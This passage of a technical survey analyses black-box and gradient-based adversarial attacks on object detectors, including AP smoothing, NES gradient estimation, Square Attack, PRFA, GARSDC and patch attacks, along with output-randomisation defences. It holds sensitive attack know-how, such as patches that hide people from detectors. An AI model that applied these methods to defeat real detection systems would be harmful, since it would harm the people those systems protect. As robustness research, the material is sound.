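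The attack has to repeat the matching at every step because the labels can change. Suppose that in the five-detection example the box with a score of 0.95 slides off its object and no other box replaces it. The labels, in ranked order, become false, true, false, true, false, and with three objects AP falls to 0.333. Keeping the displaced box at the top now lowers AP the most. An attack using the old labels would keep lowering that box's score, and AP would rise to 0.556 once the score fell to 0.45.

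NMS makes it hard for a smoothed AP to be both accurate and useful to an attack. An attack on the surviving boxes alone has the replacement problem described earlier. If the attack instead applies the evaluator's matching rule to all candidates, the car from the earlier example has one true positive, at 0.95, and two false positives, at 0.88 and 0.70. The attack would then push the score of the 0.88 box above that of the 0.95 box. Even if this worked, it would achieve nothing, because NMS would keep the promoted box and the evaluator would match it to the car.

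The attacker can avoid this by labelling every candidate that fits the car as true, as detectors do in training. The attack then lowers the scores of all three boxes together, but an object with thirty candidates counts for more than one with three. Dividing each candidate's term by the number of candidates on its object would give each object equal weight. The objective would still differ from AP, which ranks one box per object.

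Smoothed AP also has no term for the score cut-off. Removing the 0.95 true positive from the list lowers AP more than any change in its rank, but the formula contains only ranks. One remedy is to multiply each true detection's term by $G(s_i-c;\tau)$, where $c$ is the cut-off. This factor is close to 1 for a confident detection and falls to 1/2 at the cut-off, so the attack can reduce smoothed AP by pushing a true positive below the cut-off as well as by lowering its rank. The attacker must also choose the temperature of this extra sigmoid.

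Computing AP separately for each image may matter less than the theory suggests, at least in training. Chen and colleagues reached an mAP of 52.4% with one image per batch and 53.1% with eight. They suggest that objects look similar across images, as do backgrounds, which keeps their scores on a similar scale. An attack perturbs each image differently, which could make the scores less comparable across images.

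### Why reversing the sign is not enough

For an ordinary loss, an attacker only has to reverse the sign of the gradient. This also works for AP smoothed with a sigmoid, which has a true gradient, however small. It doesn't work for AP-Loss when every true detection outranks every false one, because every $L_{ij}$ is then 0, and so is every update. Reversing the sign has no effect, so the attack never changes the clean image. This would happen often, since a good detector ranks many clean images perfectly.

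Even with the ramp that replaces the step, only pairs that are misordered, or nearly so, produce an update. Scores of 0.90 and 0.60 correspond to 2.20 and 0.41 before the final sigmoid, a gap of 1.79. With $\delta=1$ this pair produces no update, and $\delta$ would have to exceed 1.79 to change that.

If the ranking already contains mistakes, a reversed sign acts on the wrong detections. In the five-detection example with a sharp step, it would push the true positive at 0.50 down and the false positive at 0.60 up, although these two are already in the order the attacker wants. It would not push the true positives at 0.95 and 0.90 at all.

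The attacker therefore has to define the reversed order as the target. The simplest way is to swap the labels and apply AP-Loss as in training, so that each false detection $j$ should outrank each true detection $i$:

$$L'_{ji}=\frac{H(s_i-s_j)}{\mathrm{rank}(j)}$$

For the pair at 0.90 and 0.60, the false detection has rank 2, so the update lowers the true score by 1/2 and raises the false one by 1/2. In the five-detection example, before division by the number of false detections, the pushes are:

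| Detection | Reversed sign | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| true, 0.95 | 0 | −0.53 |
| true, 0.90 | 0 | −0.53 |
| false, 0.60 | +0.25 | +0.67 |
| true, 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| false, 0.30 | 0 | +0.60 |

With swapped labels, the attack maximises the AP of the false detections, which is not quite the same as minimising the AP of the true ones. Both objectives reach their optimum when all false detections come first, but they can differ on which of two other rankings is better. Suppose there are six true detections and two false ones. The false detections have an AP of 0.625 if they rank first and last, and 0.583 if they rank second and third, so the first ranking is better under the swapped objective. But the AP of the true detections is 0.735 in the first ranking and 0.705 in the second, so the second is better for minimising it.

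Black-box differentiation has the same weakness, but the fix is simpler. On the correctly ordered pair, the training loss shifts the true score upwards from 0.90, which cannot change the order for any value of $\lambda$. The gradient is therefore zero, and negating it still gives zero. If the attacker instead minimises AP itself, the true score shifts downwards, and the second ranking reverses this pair for any $\lambda$ above 0.30. With $\lambda=0.5$, for example, the true score becomes 0.40 and the gradient is +2 for the true detection and −2 for the false one, so descent lowers the true score and raises the false one.

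Shortcuts that reduce the computation needed for training can also hinder an attack. RetinaNet compares between 100,000 and a million box-and-class scores per image, and Chen and colleagues skip every false candidate that scores more than $\delta$ below the lowest true one. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* similarly discards up to 95% of the wrong pairs, starting with the lowest-scoring. These candidates barely affect the current AP, but an attacker could turn them into new false positives, and the optimisation does not raise the scores of candidates left out of the calculation.

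### Detectors trained on AP under attack

Chen and colleagues tested adversarial images only to see whether training on AP makes a detector harder to fool. They trained the same detector with four losses and measured mAP on the VOC 2007 test set at an IoU threshold of 0.5. In the patch tests, they covered the centre of each object with a patch half as wide or half as high as the object. They also adapted DeepFool from classifiers to detectors. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a model's predictions, and a higher DeepFool figure means the attack needed a larger perturbation.

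| Training loss | Clean | Black patch | Adversarial patch | Random noise | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with hard examples | 81.5 | 63.1 | 67.8 | 65.5 | 14.7 |
| Focal loss | 80.9 | 60.9 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 14.9 |
| AUC loss | 79.7 | 61.9 | 66.8 | 63.7 | 15.6 |
| AP-Loss | 82.3 | 65.2 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 16.4 |

AP-Loss came first in every column, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it makes detectors more robust. They suggest that comparing boxes with one another during training teaches the detector to use more of the surrounding image. The adversarial patch results give this little support. AP-Loss led cross-entropy by 0.8 points on clean images and by 1.1 under the patch, and the detector trained with AUC loss, another ranking loss, lost the fewest points under the patch. The results for random noise and DeepFool are clearer. DeepFool needed a perturbation about 12% larger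 against the AP-Loss detector than against the cross-entropy detector.

By later standards the attacks were weak. A plain black patch, which only hides part of the object, lowered mAP more than the adversarial patch did on all four detectors. None of the tests in the table ran PGD on the detector's own loss, the kind of attack TOG used to reduce several detectors to less than 3% mAP. The tests do not show how much of AP-Loss's lead would remain under a strong white-box attack on either the training loss or a smoothed AP.

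## The case for estimating a gradient from queries

Smoothing AP with a sigmoid requires the detector's weights and a separate approximation for each stage of the scoring. An attacker can avoid both by averaging over random noise. The attacker adds noise to the image many times, runs the detector on each noisy copy, computes the metric from its output, and works out which changes lowered the metric. NMS, matching and ranking can stay as they are because the attacker only needs the metric's final value.

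### How noise smooths a step

Let $f(x)$ be any number that the attacker can compute from the detector's output on image $x$, such as AP. Its smoothed version, like the probit loss, is an average over Gaussian noise:

$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E_{u\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\bigl[f(x+\sigma u)\bigr]$$

Here $u$ holds one independent draw from the standard normal distribution for each entry of the image, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

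If $f$ depends on a single number $x$ and jumps from 0 to 1 at $x=a$, then $f_\sigma(x)$ is the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ exceeds $a$. This probability rises gradually as $x$ increases past $a$, so $f_\sigma$ has a nonzero slope everywhere, even where $f$ is flat.

In the five-detection example, suppose noise of width 0.1 affects only the score of the false positive at 0.60. About 16% of the noisy scores fall below 0.50, where AP is 1. Nearly all the others lie between 0.50 and 0.90, where AP is 0.917. The average AP is 0.930, and its slope is −0.21. But 97% of this slope comes from the jump at 0.50, which the false positive has already passed, and only about 2% comes from the jump at 0.90, which the attacker wants to reach. Averaging over noise therefore gives the most weight to the nearest jump, as a sigmoid does.

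### From an average to a gradient

The attacker can compute the gradient of $f_\sigma$ without differentiating $f$. Writing $y=x+\sigma u$ for the noisy image turns the average into an integral:

$$f_\sigma(x)=\int f(y)\,p_x(y)\,dy$$

where $p_x$ is the density of a Gaussian centred on $x$. Moving $x$ changes only this density, which is smooth. The gradient of $\log p_x(y)$ with respect to $x$ is $(y-x)/\sigma^2$, which equals $u/\sigma$, and therefore

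$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{f(x+\sigma u)\,u}{\sigma}\right]$$

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses this identity to attack image classifiers. The attacker draws noise directions, multiplies each by the value of $f$ it produces, and averages the results.

In this plain form, the estimate is very noisy. If AP is 0.917 for every sample, each one contributes 0.917 times a random direction, and these contributions cancel only slowly. With 50 samples in the example above, this noise has a standard deviation of 1.3, about six times the slope that the attacker wants to measure. Subtracting $f(x)$ from every value removes the constant without changing the expected result, because $u$ averages to zero. Ilyas and colleagues instead try each direction forwards and backwards:

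$$\hat g=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i$$

The constant cancels within each pair, and $q$ directions cost $2q$ queries.

### The price of using fewer queries

The older way to estimate a gradient is to change one entry of the image at a time. *ZOO* (2017), an early black-box attack on classifiers, runs the model twice for each entry, so a full gradient for $d$ entries requires $2d$ queries. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 entries, so one gradient would take 540,000 queries. *ZOO* therefore updates only a few entries at a time.

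With random directions, the number of queries per step does not depend on the size of the image, but the accuracy does. If $f$ is nearly linear over the width of the noise and $g$ is its gradient, the paired estimate is correct on average, with an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2=\frac{d+1}{q}\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

With 50 directions and 270,000 entries, the squared error of the estimate is 5,400 times the squared length of the gradient, and the estimated direction is about 89.2 degrees away from the true gradient.

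Such an estimate can still be useful. With 100 queries, an attacker could measure 50 entries of the gradient exactly and change only the corresponding input entries, which makes about 0.02% of the progress of a full signed step. The attacker could instead estimate the gradient from 50 random directions and change every input entry by the sign of the estimate. If the entries of the gradient roughly follow a bell curve, this moves 50.4% of the input entries in the right direction and makes about 1.4% of the progress of a full step. New random directions at every step keep the errors from accumulating in one direction.

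Ilyas and colleagues derive their estimator, NES, from natural evolution strategies and feed the sign of the estimate to PGD. Zeroth-order signSGD, another attack of this type, also keeps only the sign. According to *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, using only the sign can reduce the harm from noise in the gradient. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts both methods as components of a newer attack.

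With a perturbation budget of 0.05, NES made an ImageNet classifier output the attacker's chosen class for 99.2% of images, using a median of 11,550 queries. Ilyas and colleagues say this is two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks needed. They also cite a commercial image filter that charged \$2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so the median attack would cost about \$22.

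### When every sample misses the jump

Averaging over noise gives AP a gradient in theory, but an attacker has to estimate it from a limited number of samples. Suppose that the nearest jump in AP lies three noise widths from the current image, and that the boundary is roughly flat at that scale. A noisy copy crosses it with a probability of 0.00135. The probability that 50 copies all miss it is

$$(1-0.00135)^{50}\approx 0.93$$

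In that case all 50 AP values are identical, so every difference is zero and the estimated gradient is too. The attacker would need about 2,200 samples for a single step to have a 95% chance of at least one crossing.

It also does not help much if one of the 50 samples happens to cross the boundary. The estimated slope towards the boundary is then about fifteen times too steep, because an event that should happen once in 740 samples has happened once in 50. The estimate also includes all of that sample's noise, most of which has nothing to do with the crossing. Taking the sign of the estimate limits the step size but does not correct the direction.

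Wider noise makes crossings more likely. If the width doubles, the jump is only 1.5 widths away, and the probability that all 50 samples miss it falls to about 3%. But the average then blends many jumps from a larger region. Many of the noisy images would also exceed the perturbation budget, so the attack may not be able to achieve a fall in AP measured on them.

Convergence theory gives little support for this approach. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) derives a worst-case bound on how many steps a gradient-estimating attack may need, and this bound grows with the cube of $d$. The bound also assumes that the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the image, which is false for AP wherever it jumps.

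Ilyas and colleagues measured how many queries an attack needs when the classifier's output is a step function, using a version of their attack that receives only the top label. They average a score based on this label over random noise, and start from an image of the target class so that the top label is the target from the beginning. The attack succeeded on 90% of images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. That is about 54 times the median of 49,624 for a similar attack that also received the top label's probability.

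Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to querying mAP in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*. They attacked a system that reads a page and returns only text, and tried to reduce the similarity between that text and the text from the clean page. With four random directions per step and at most 181 queries per page, the attack did not bring the similarity down to the required 0.05 on any of the nine pages. Sun and colleagues warn that the signal can disappear when the system rounds the image to whole brightness levels and compresses it. A detector that accepts only ordinary image files would also round away very small noise. The pilot is small, and four directions would give a poor estimate even for a smooth objective, so the result does not show how much the discrete output contributed to the failure.

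### Querying scores instead of mAP

Practical attacks avoid these flat regions by querying a quantity that changes gradually, such as a confidence score or the overlap between a box and its object. Random-search attacks such as Square Attack and PRFA also query continuous objectives but do not estimate a gradient.

The highest confidence for a class is a convenient objective. NMS never deletes the highest-scoring box of a class, so this maximum is the same before and after NMS. It changes gradually until it reaches the score cut-off, where the class disappears from the output. A sum over all returned boxes is less smooth because it jumps whenever NMS starts or stops deleting a box.

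Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, use such a sum to hide people from detectors. For every detected person, they multiply the objectness by the probability of the class "person". They then add up the products and search for a patch that lowers the total. Lowering objectness alone worked less well. The same patch has to work on many images, so testing one direction takes a query for each image.

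Lapid and colleagues save queries mainly by searching a smaller space. The patch has 196,608 entries, but a generative network pretrained on photographs produces it from only 128 numbers, and the attack estimates the gradient with respect to those numbers. For a nearly linear loss, the formula above implies that 50 directions would give an estimate about 58 degrees from the true gradient in the smaller space, compared with 89 degrees in pixel space. But the attack can only find patches that the network can generate. Lapid and colleagues report that it outperformed the five other black-box attacks they tested. According to a later comparison by MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, it lowered the AP of Tiny-YOLOv3 by 43 points, to 23.2%, within 110,000 queries.

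### PatchBandit and BB-Patch

That comparison comes from *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), in which MohajerAnsari and colleagues present PatchBandit, an attack that makes a separate patch for each image. It finds the class with the highest confidence in the clean image, and its objective is the fall in that class's confidence. At each step, it uses a learned rule to place the patch, then updates the patch's pixels with NES. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch.

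An attack succeeds if the confidence falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower. The budget limits the number of queries and the size of the patch, but the pixels inside the patch can take any value. MohajerAnsari and colleagues give two sets of median query counts for the same full method, one in their main results and one in a comparison of patch sizes:

| Detector | Success rate (%) | Median patch area (% of image) | Median queries, main results | Median queries, patch-size comparison |
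|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5 | 8.32 | 1,079 | 49 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7 | 0.92 | 177 | 8 |
| YOLOS | 59.1 | 8.32 | 290 | 290 |

The two query counts for YOLOv5, 49 and 1,079, differ by a factor of 22. MohajerAnsari and colleagues use the lower count for their main efficiency claim, that their attack needs more than 1,000 times fewer queries than the one by Lapid and colleagues. With the higher count, it would need about 100 times fewer. Both figures compare a patch made for one image with a patch that has to work on many. The paper also lists a confidence drop of 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 89.7% when each success requires a drop of at least 0.25.

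The experiments only weakly support the learned placement. Removing its information about the scene slightly raised the success rate on YOLOv5, to 78.9%, and on YOLOS, to 61.3%, and barely changed it on Faster R-CNN. The information did reduce the median number of queries on Faster R-CNN from 353 to 177. However, it includes the distance to the nearest ground-truth box, which a real attacker would have to estimate from the detector's predictions on the clean image.

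Patch size had a clearer effect. Letting the patch grow sooner cut the median on YOLOv5 from 1,079 queries to 529 with almost the same success rate. A patch fixed at 160 pixels across, covering 14.8% of the image, needed a median of only 133 queries but succeeded on fewer images (71.1%). In the comparison of patch sizes, the same fixed patch took a median of five queries on Faster R-CNN. If that count is right, the estimated gradient cannot have contributed much, and a large patch with a nearly random pattern was often enough. The objective also allows the patch to cover the object itself.

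None of these success rates translates directly into mAP. A bicycle that the detector now labels as a motorbike counts as a success, and so does an image in which the detector misses one class but still finds every other object.

*BB-Patch* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024) tests its attack on image classifiers, although MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe it as an attack on detectors. The attack combines an estimated gradient with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and trains one patch for use on many images. On ImageNet, the patch lowered the accuracy of a ResNet50 classifier from 68.02% to 34.21%. On photographs of distracted drivers, the attack lowered another ResNet50's accuracy to 51.20%, compared with 65.70% for a white-box patch, but on VGG16 the white-box patch lowered accuracy more. These results show that a patch trained from queries can compete with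 one trained on gradients, but not how efficiently it would attack a detector.

### Scores that mislead the attacker

An attacker who compares scores needs the detector's owner to report them accurately, so one defence is to add random noise to the output. Suppose a trial perturbation changes a score by 0.001 and the owner adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score. The noise in the difference between two scores is then about fourteen times the change the attacker is trying to measure. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) reports that noise of this size protected classifiers against black-box attacks without reducing their accuracy.

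The attacker can repeat each query and average the answers, although in this example it would take about 200 repeats to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. Javeri and colleagues therefore propose the gradient confusion defence, which uses no randomness. It changes the probabilities that a classifier returns so that the apparent gradient points as far as possible from the real one, while keeping the top label the same and limiting the total change. Repeating a query gives the same misleading answer, so averaging does not help.

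Javeri and colleagues tested the gradient confusion defence on 1,000 images per dataset, with at most 1,000 queries per image. The attack closest to NES was Bandits, which carries its gradient estimate over from one step to the next. With a limit on the largest pixel change, the defence cut Bandits' success rate from 98.0% to 28.1% on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and from 87.1% to 35.7% on an ImageNet ResNet-50. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a defence that multiplies the classifier's raw scores by a random factor, was slightly more effective on CIFAR-10 (25.1%) but less effective on ImageNet (47.8%). The gradient confusion defence did not reduce clean accuracy, but it added about 15% to the running time.

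Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish the cause of these results. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction given by the defended scores was on average 25 to 28 degrees away from the direction without the defence. An attacker who followed the misleading direction exactly would still make about 89% of the normal progress on a small step.

They also tried two attacks adapted to defences, which succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images with a transformer classifier. An ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% with the same model, so these results do not show how well the defence would withstand an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

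All of these tests used classifiers, and the defence's effect on detectors is unknown. A classifier returns one set of probabilities and is usually judged by its top label, which the defence preserves. A detector returns many boxes, and its AP depends on the order of their scores. On ImageNet, the defence changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, which could lower the top one by up to 0.29. In the five-detection example, the same reduction would lower the true positive's score from 0.50 to 0.21, below the cut-off of 0.25. The box would disappear and AP would fall from 0.917 to 0.667, without any attack. A version for detectors would therefore have to keep each box on the same side of the cut-off, preserve the ranking, and deal with attackers who measure changes in the boxes' positions instead of their scores.

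## The case for random and evolutionary search

A gradient estimate depends on how much the metric changes from one trial image to the next. A simpler search compares two images by a number called the fitness, keeps the more damaging image and tries another change. It needs no derivative, so the fitness can jump or stay flat as the image changes. The attacks in this section all compute the fitness from scores, labels or boxes, although in principle it could be AP itself. Only some of the papers use mAP to measure the result.

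### Random search and Square Attack

Random search goes back to Rastrigin's work in 1963. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses it to attack image classifiers. Its fitness function is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and the attack succeeds once this margin is negative.

When the budget limits the largest change to any pixel, Square Attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in a stripe up or down at random by the full budget $\epsilon$. At each step, it picks a square at a random position and resets each colour channel inside it to either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ from the clean image. It keeps the new square if the margin falls and otherwise restores the old pixels. Almost every colour value therefore differs from the clean image by the full budget throughout the attack.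 The first squares cover 5% of the image, and this area halves eight times over 10,000 queries. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 3.

The choice of updates greatly affects how many queries the attack needs. On 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 classifier, the full method needed 73 queries on average. Scattering the same number of changed pixels over the image and drawing a separate sign for each raised the average to 401. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the advantage of squares to the small filters that convolutional networks slide over an image. A change affects a filter's output most when it fills the filter's window. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 positions for a 3 by 3 filter, a 3 by 12 strip contains 10, and a 2 by 18 strip contains none.

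Square Attack can also succeed when gradients are misleading. On a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist attacks, PGD with 100 random restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. This is a good reason to run a search-based attack when measuring robustness, even with full access to the weights.

### Searching on flat ground

A search can run on any fitness function but may not make progress. The convergence proof by Andriushchenko and colleagues assumes a smooth objective and covers a variant of their attack that draws a sign for each pixel separately. AP is not smooth, and in its flat regions candidates get equal scores, so comparing them does not show which is better.

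In the earlier five-detection example, a false positive scores 0.60 and has to pass 0.90 before AP falls from 0.917 to 0.806. If a trial square raises that score to 0.85, AP stays at 0.917, so a search that keeps only changes that lower AP discards the square and starts again from 0.60. If the fitness were the false positive's own score, the search would keep the square, and a small further rise would lower AP. Accepting ties in AP does not solve this, because the search then drifts at random and is as likely to lose the gain as to extend it.

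Random search can be much faster on a nearly linear fitness than on a stepped one. If random changes are equally likely in either direction, about half of all trials improve a nearly linear fitness. If instead the nearest jump lies three noise widths away, as in the earlier example for gradient estimates, only one trial in 740 crosses it, so 4,000 queries would yield about five improvements.

In the rare case that a random perturbation lowers AP, search makes better use of it than a gradient estimate does, because search keeps the successful image itself, which is already within the perturbation budget. Square Attack's early updates also change a large area of the image by the full budget, so they are probably more likely than fine noise to cross a jump in AP.

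A search that only compares candidates can also use a fitness function that no gradient method could. The attacker could compare two images by AP first and, if they tie, by how far the true boxes' scores have fallen or the false boxes' scores have risen. The search would then make progress even when AP stays the same, without ever accepting a higher AP. The attacker would still need the ground truth and would have to compute AP for each image separately. None of the attacks described below uses this approach.

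The same freedom lets an attacker search over something other than pixels. In *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) place round stickers on a 3D model of a vehicle. Random search adjusts the number, size and position of the stickers, and a renderer draws the vehicle from several viewpoints. The fitness is the detector's objectness score averaged over those viewpoints, not mAP. The stickers reduced detection performance by an average of 74.29% across four detectors.

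### PRFA: moving boxes and lowering scores

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, adapted random search to detectors in an attack called PRFA, which they presented at the ICCV conference in 2021. Their attacker receives only the boxes that survive NMS, each with its top label and score. The attack minimises

$$H=\sum_{n,m}\begin{cases}\mathrm{IoU}(b_n,g_m) & \text{if } s_n\ge 0.9\\[2pt] \lambda\,(s_n-s'_n) & \text{if } s_n<0.9\end{cases}$$

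The sum runs over every pair of a predicted box $b_n$ and a ground-truth box $g_m$ of the same class. The box's score is $s_n$, and $s'_n$ is the highest score it gives to any other class. For a confident box, the attack reduces the overlap with the object, and for a less confident one it reduces the lead of the predicted class. (The second part needs the runner-up's score, which goes beyond the access that Liang and colleagues assume.)

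$H$ jumps when a score crosses 0.9. Suppose a box has an IoU of 0.60, its runner-up class scores 0.05, and $\lambda=1$. If a change to the image lowers the box's score from 0.91 to 0.89, the box's contribution to $H$ rises from 0.60 to 0.84, so the search rejects the change. With $\lambda=0.5$, the contribution would fall to 0.42 and the search would accept the change. A search that only compares fitness values can work despite jumps, but the fitness must still rank more harmful images above less harmful ones.

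The fitness $H$ also does not reward false positives, although adding them is one of the two ways to lower mAP. A confident invented box that overlaps no object adds nothing to the sum, and a less confident one can even increase it. Liang and colleagues use mAP only to evaluate the attack.

PRFA changes Square Attack's search in three ways:

- It restricts the search to regions that probably contain objects, because white-box perturbations tend to concentrate on objects' outlines and other critical points. Liang and colleagues considered finding these regions with a second detector, but their reported experiments use only the attacked detector's own boxes.
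- It changes several places per query, starting with four and falling to one. With a smooth objective, their analysis predicts that this speeds up convergence.
- It reverses the sign of the perturbation in one half of each square. The two halves then push the detector in opposite directions, which makes it more likely to split the region into different boxes.

Liang and colleagues tested PRFA on 100 COCO images with a budget of 0.05 and at most 4,000 queries per image. They gave the other query attacks the same objective and about the same number of queries. SignHunter, one of these, works out only the sign of each gradient entry. The table shows mAP after each attack:

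| Detector | Clean | NES | Signed zeroth-order steps | SignHunter | Square Attack | PRFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Because the attacks shared the same objective, these results are the most direct evidence that search works better than gradient estimation against detectors. NES barely lowered mAP on any of the four detectors, while Square Attack cut it by nearly half or more on each. Some of the gap may come from how well each attack was tuned. PRFA's lead over Square Attack is less certain. PRFA was clearly better on Faster R-CNN, but Square Attack lowered mAP further on FCOS. With only 100 images for 80 classes, the AP of a class can depend on a few objects, so differences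 of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

In an ablation on Faster R-CNN, restricting the search region lowered the detector's mAP under attack from 0.28 to 0.26. Adding only the sign flips brought it to 0.24, adding only the parallel squares to 0.22, and adding both to 0.21. The flips therefore lowered mAP only slightly further once the squares ran in parallel, though they reduced the average number of queries from 3,513 to 3,331.

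PRFA did not find the most damaging perturbations within its budget. Images made to attack FCOS lowered YOLOv3's mAP to 0.16, while searching on YOLOv3 itself only lowered it to 0.24. White-box access made a larger difference, with three gradient attacks on Faster R-CNN reducing mAP to between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with 0.21 for PRFA. But when Liang and colleagues transferred the gradient-attack images to the other three detectors, mAP stayed between 0.39 and 0.51, so gradients from a different detector were much less useful than querying the target.

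### An earlier attack without scores

Liang and colleagues describe PRFA as, to their knowledge, the first query-based black-box attack on object detection. A year earlier, *An adversarial attack on DNN-based black-box object detectors* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) presented the Evaporate Attack. It optimises the image using only the detector's predicted positions and labels, so it also requires running the detector on trial images.

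Wang and colleagues' Evaporate Attack hid all objects in 84% of cases on YOLOv3 and 48% on Faster R-CNN. Its attacker has less information than PRFA's and could not use AP as a fitness function, because AP ranks detections by score and the attacker sees no scores. Box positions still give it a quantity that changes gradually. The attack's success rates are not comparable with PRFA's results, because they count only the cases in which every object disappeared. An image with nine of its ten objects hidden counts as a failure, although its recall has fallen by 90%.

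### GARSDC: true and false boxes together

Liang, Li and colleagues (2022), a partly overlapping team, added false positives to the fitness function in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*. Their attack, GARSDC, is a genetic algorithm with random subset selection and divide-and-conquer. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of trial perturbations. In each round, weaker members copy parts of fitter ones (crossover) and then undergo small random changes (mutation).

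The attack first compares the detector's boxes with the ground truth and sorts them into true and false positives. For a box $i$ of class $c$, it computes how far the best other class leads:

$$m_i=\max_{l\ne c} f_l(x',i)-f_c(x',i)$$

Here $f_l$ is the box's score for class $l$. GARSDC then minimises

$$F=-\tfrac12\sum_{i\in\mathrm{TP}}m_i+\tfrac12\sum_{i\in\mathrm{FP}}m_i$$

Lowering the first term pushes true boxes towards a wrong class, while lowering the second raises the detector's confidence in false boxes. Raising a false box's confidence above 0.95 therefore still lowers the second term, even if the box already outranks every true positive and the increase cannot reduce AP.

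Liang and colleagues expect the false boxes to stop a second-best box from replacing a suppressed one. They do not explain how, but NMS could have this effect. Suppose an object is 100 pixels wide and the detector predicts two boxes of the same size, one shifted 35 pixels to the right and the other 10. The first has an IoU of 0.48 with the object and is a false positive under VOC's rule. The second has an IoU of 0.82 and would be a true positive. The boxes have an IoU of 0.60 with each other, so if the first scores higher, NMS with a threshold of 0.5 deletes the second.

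The two aims conflict when one trial image suppresses the true boxes more and another strengthens the false ones more. The equal weights in $F$ settle such cases, but they also make the size of each term matter. Squaring one of the two terms could change which image the search chooses, whereas squaring AP in a search on AP alone would not, because squaring preserves the order of AP values.

The search proceeds in four steps:

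1. It starts from two perturbations made with gradients on surrogate detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD. Liang and colleagues surveyed more than 40 detectors and found that over 80% used networks of the ResNet family, so they expected perturbations made on one to carry over to many others. SSD uses the older VGG16 network, which adds variety.
2. It picks a random square covering 5% of the image at first and less later, as in Square Attack. Only boxes that overlap the square count towards its fitness, weighted by their IoU with it. The attack discards a square that has no connection to any box.
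3. It divides the square into four parts and runs the genetic algorithm on each. With a population of two, the weaker perturbation copies from the fitter one and then mutates.
4. It combines the improved parts, searches once more among them and keeps the best result.

The third and fourth steps address the number of variables. A perturbation of a whole image has more than two million entries, too many for an ordinary genetic algorithm to optimise in a few thousand queries.

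Liang and colleagues again used mAP only as the yardstick, with the same limit of 4,000 queries and the same budget as PRFA:

| Detector | Clean mAP | After PRFA | After GARSDC | Queries, PRFA | Queries, GARSDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 3,500 | 1,837 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3,395 | 3,106 |
| GFL | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 3,570 | 1,838 |
| CenterNet | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 3,697 | 2,817 |
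| YOLOX | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 3,220 | 2,691 |
| DetectoRS | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 3,925 | 2,938 |

GARSDC lowered mAP further than PRFA on all six detectors, by about 12 points on average. According to the abstract, queries fall "by about 1000 times", but in the results they fall by about 1,000 per image, which is less than a third. These counts exclude the gradient steps on the two surrogates.

### What the ablation credits

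Liang and colleagues took GARSDC apart on two detectors. "One surrogate" below means a starting perturbation made on a network of the ResNet type:

| Attack | mAP on GFL | mAP on YOLOX | Queries on GFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRFA | 0.31 | 0.31 | 3,571 |
| PRFA with GARSDC's objective | 0.27 | 0.28 | 3,604 |
| PRFA started from one surrogate | 0.21 | 0.31 | 3,359 |
| Genetic algorithm on the whole image, one surrogate | 0.25 | 0.42 | 3,401 |
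| The same with random subsets | 0.20 | 0.29 | 3,133 |
| The same with divide and conquer | 0.18 | 0.31 | 3,037 |
| Full GARSDC, two surrogates | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1,838 |

Changing only PRFA's objective lowered mAP by 0.04 on GFL and 0.03 on YOLOX. Changing only its starting point lowered mAP by 0.10 on GFL but had no effect on YOLOX. The new starting point was a perturbation made on a ResNet surrogate, which resembled GFL. It probably did not help on YOLOX because YOLOX's network does not belong to the ResNet family.

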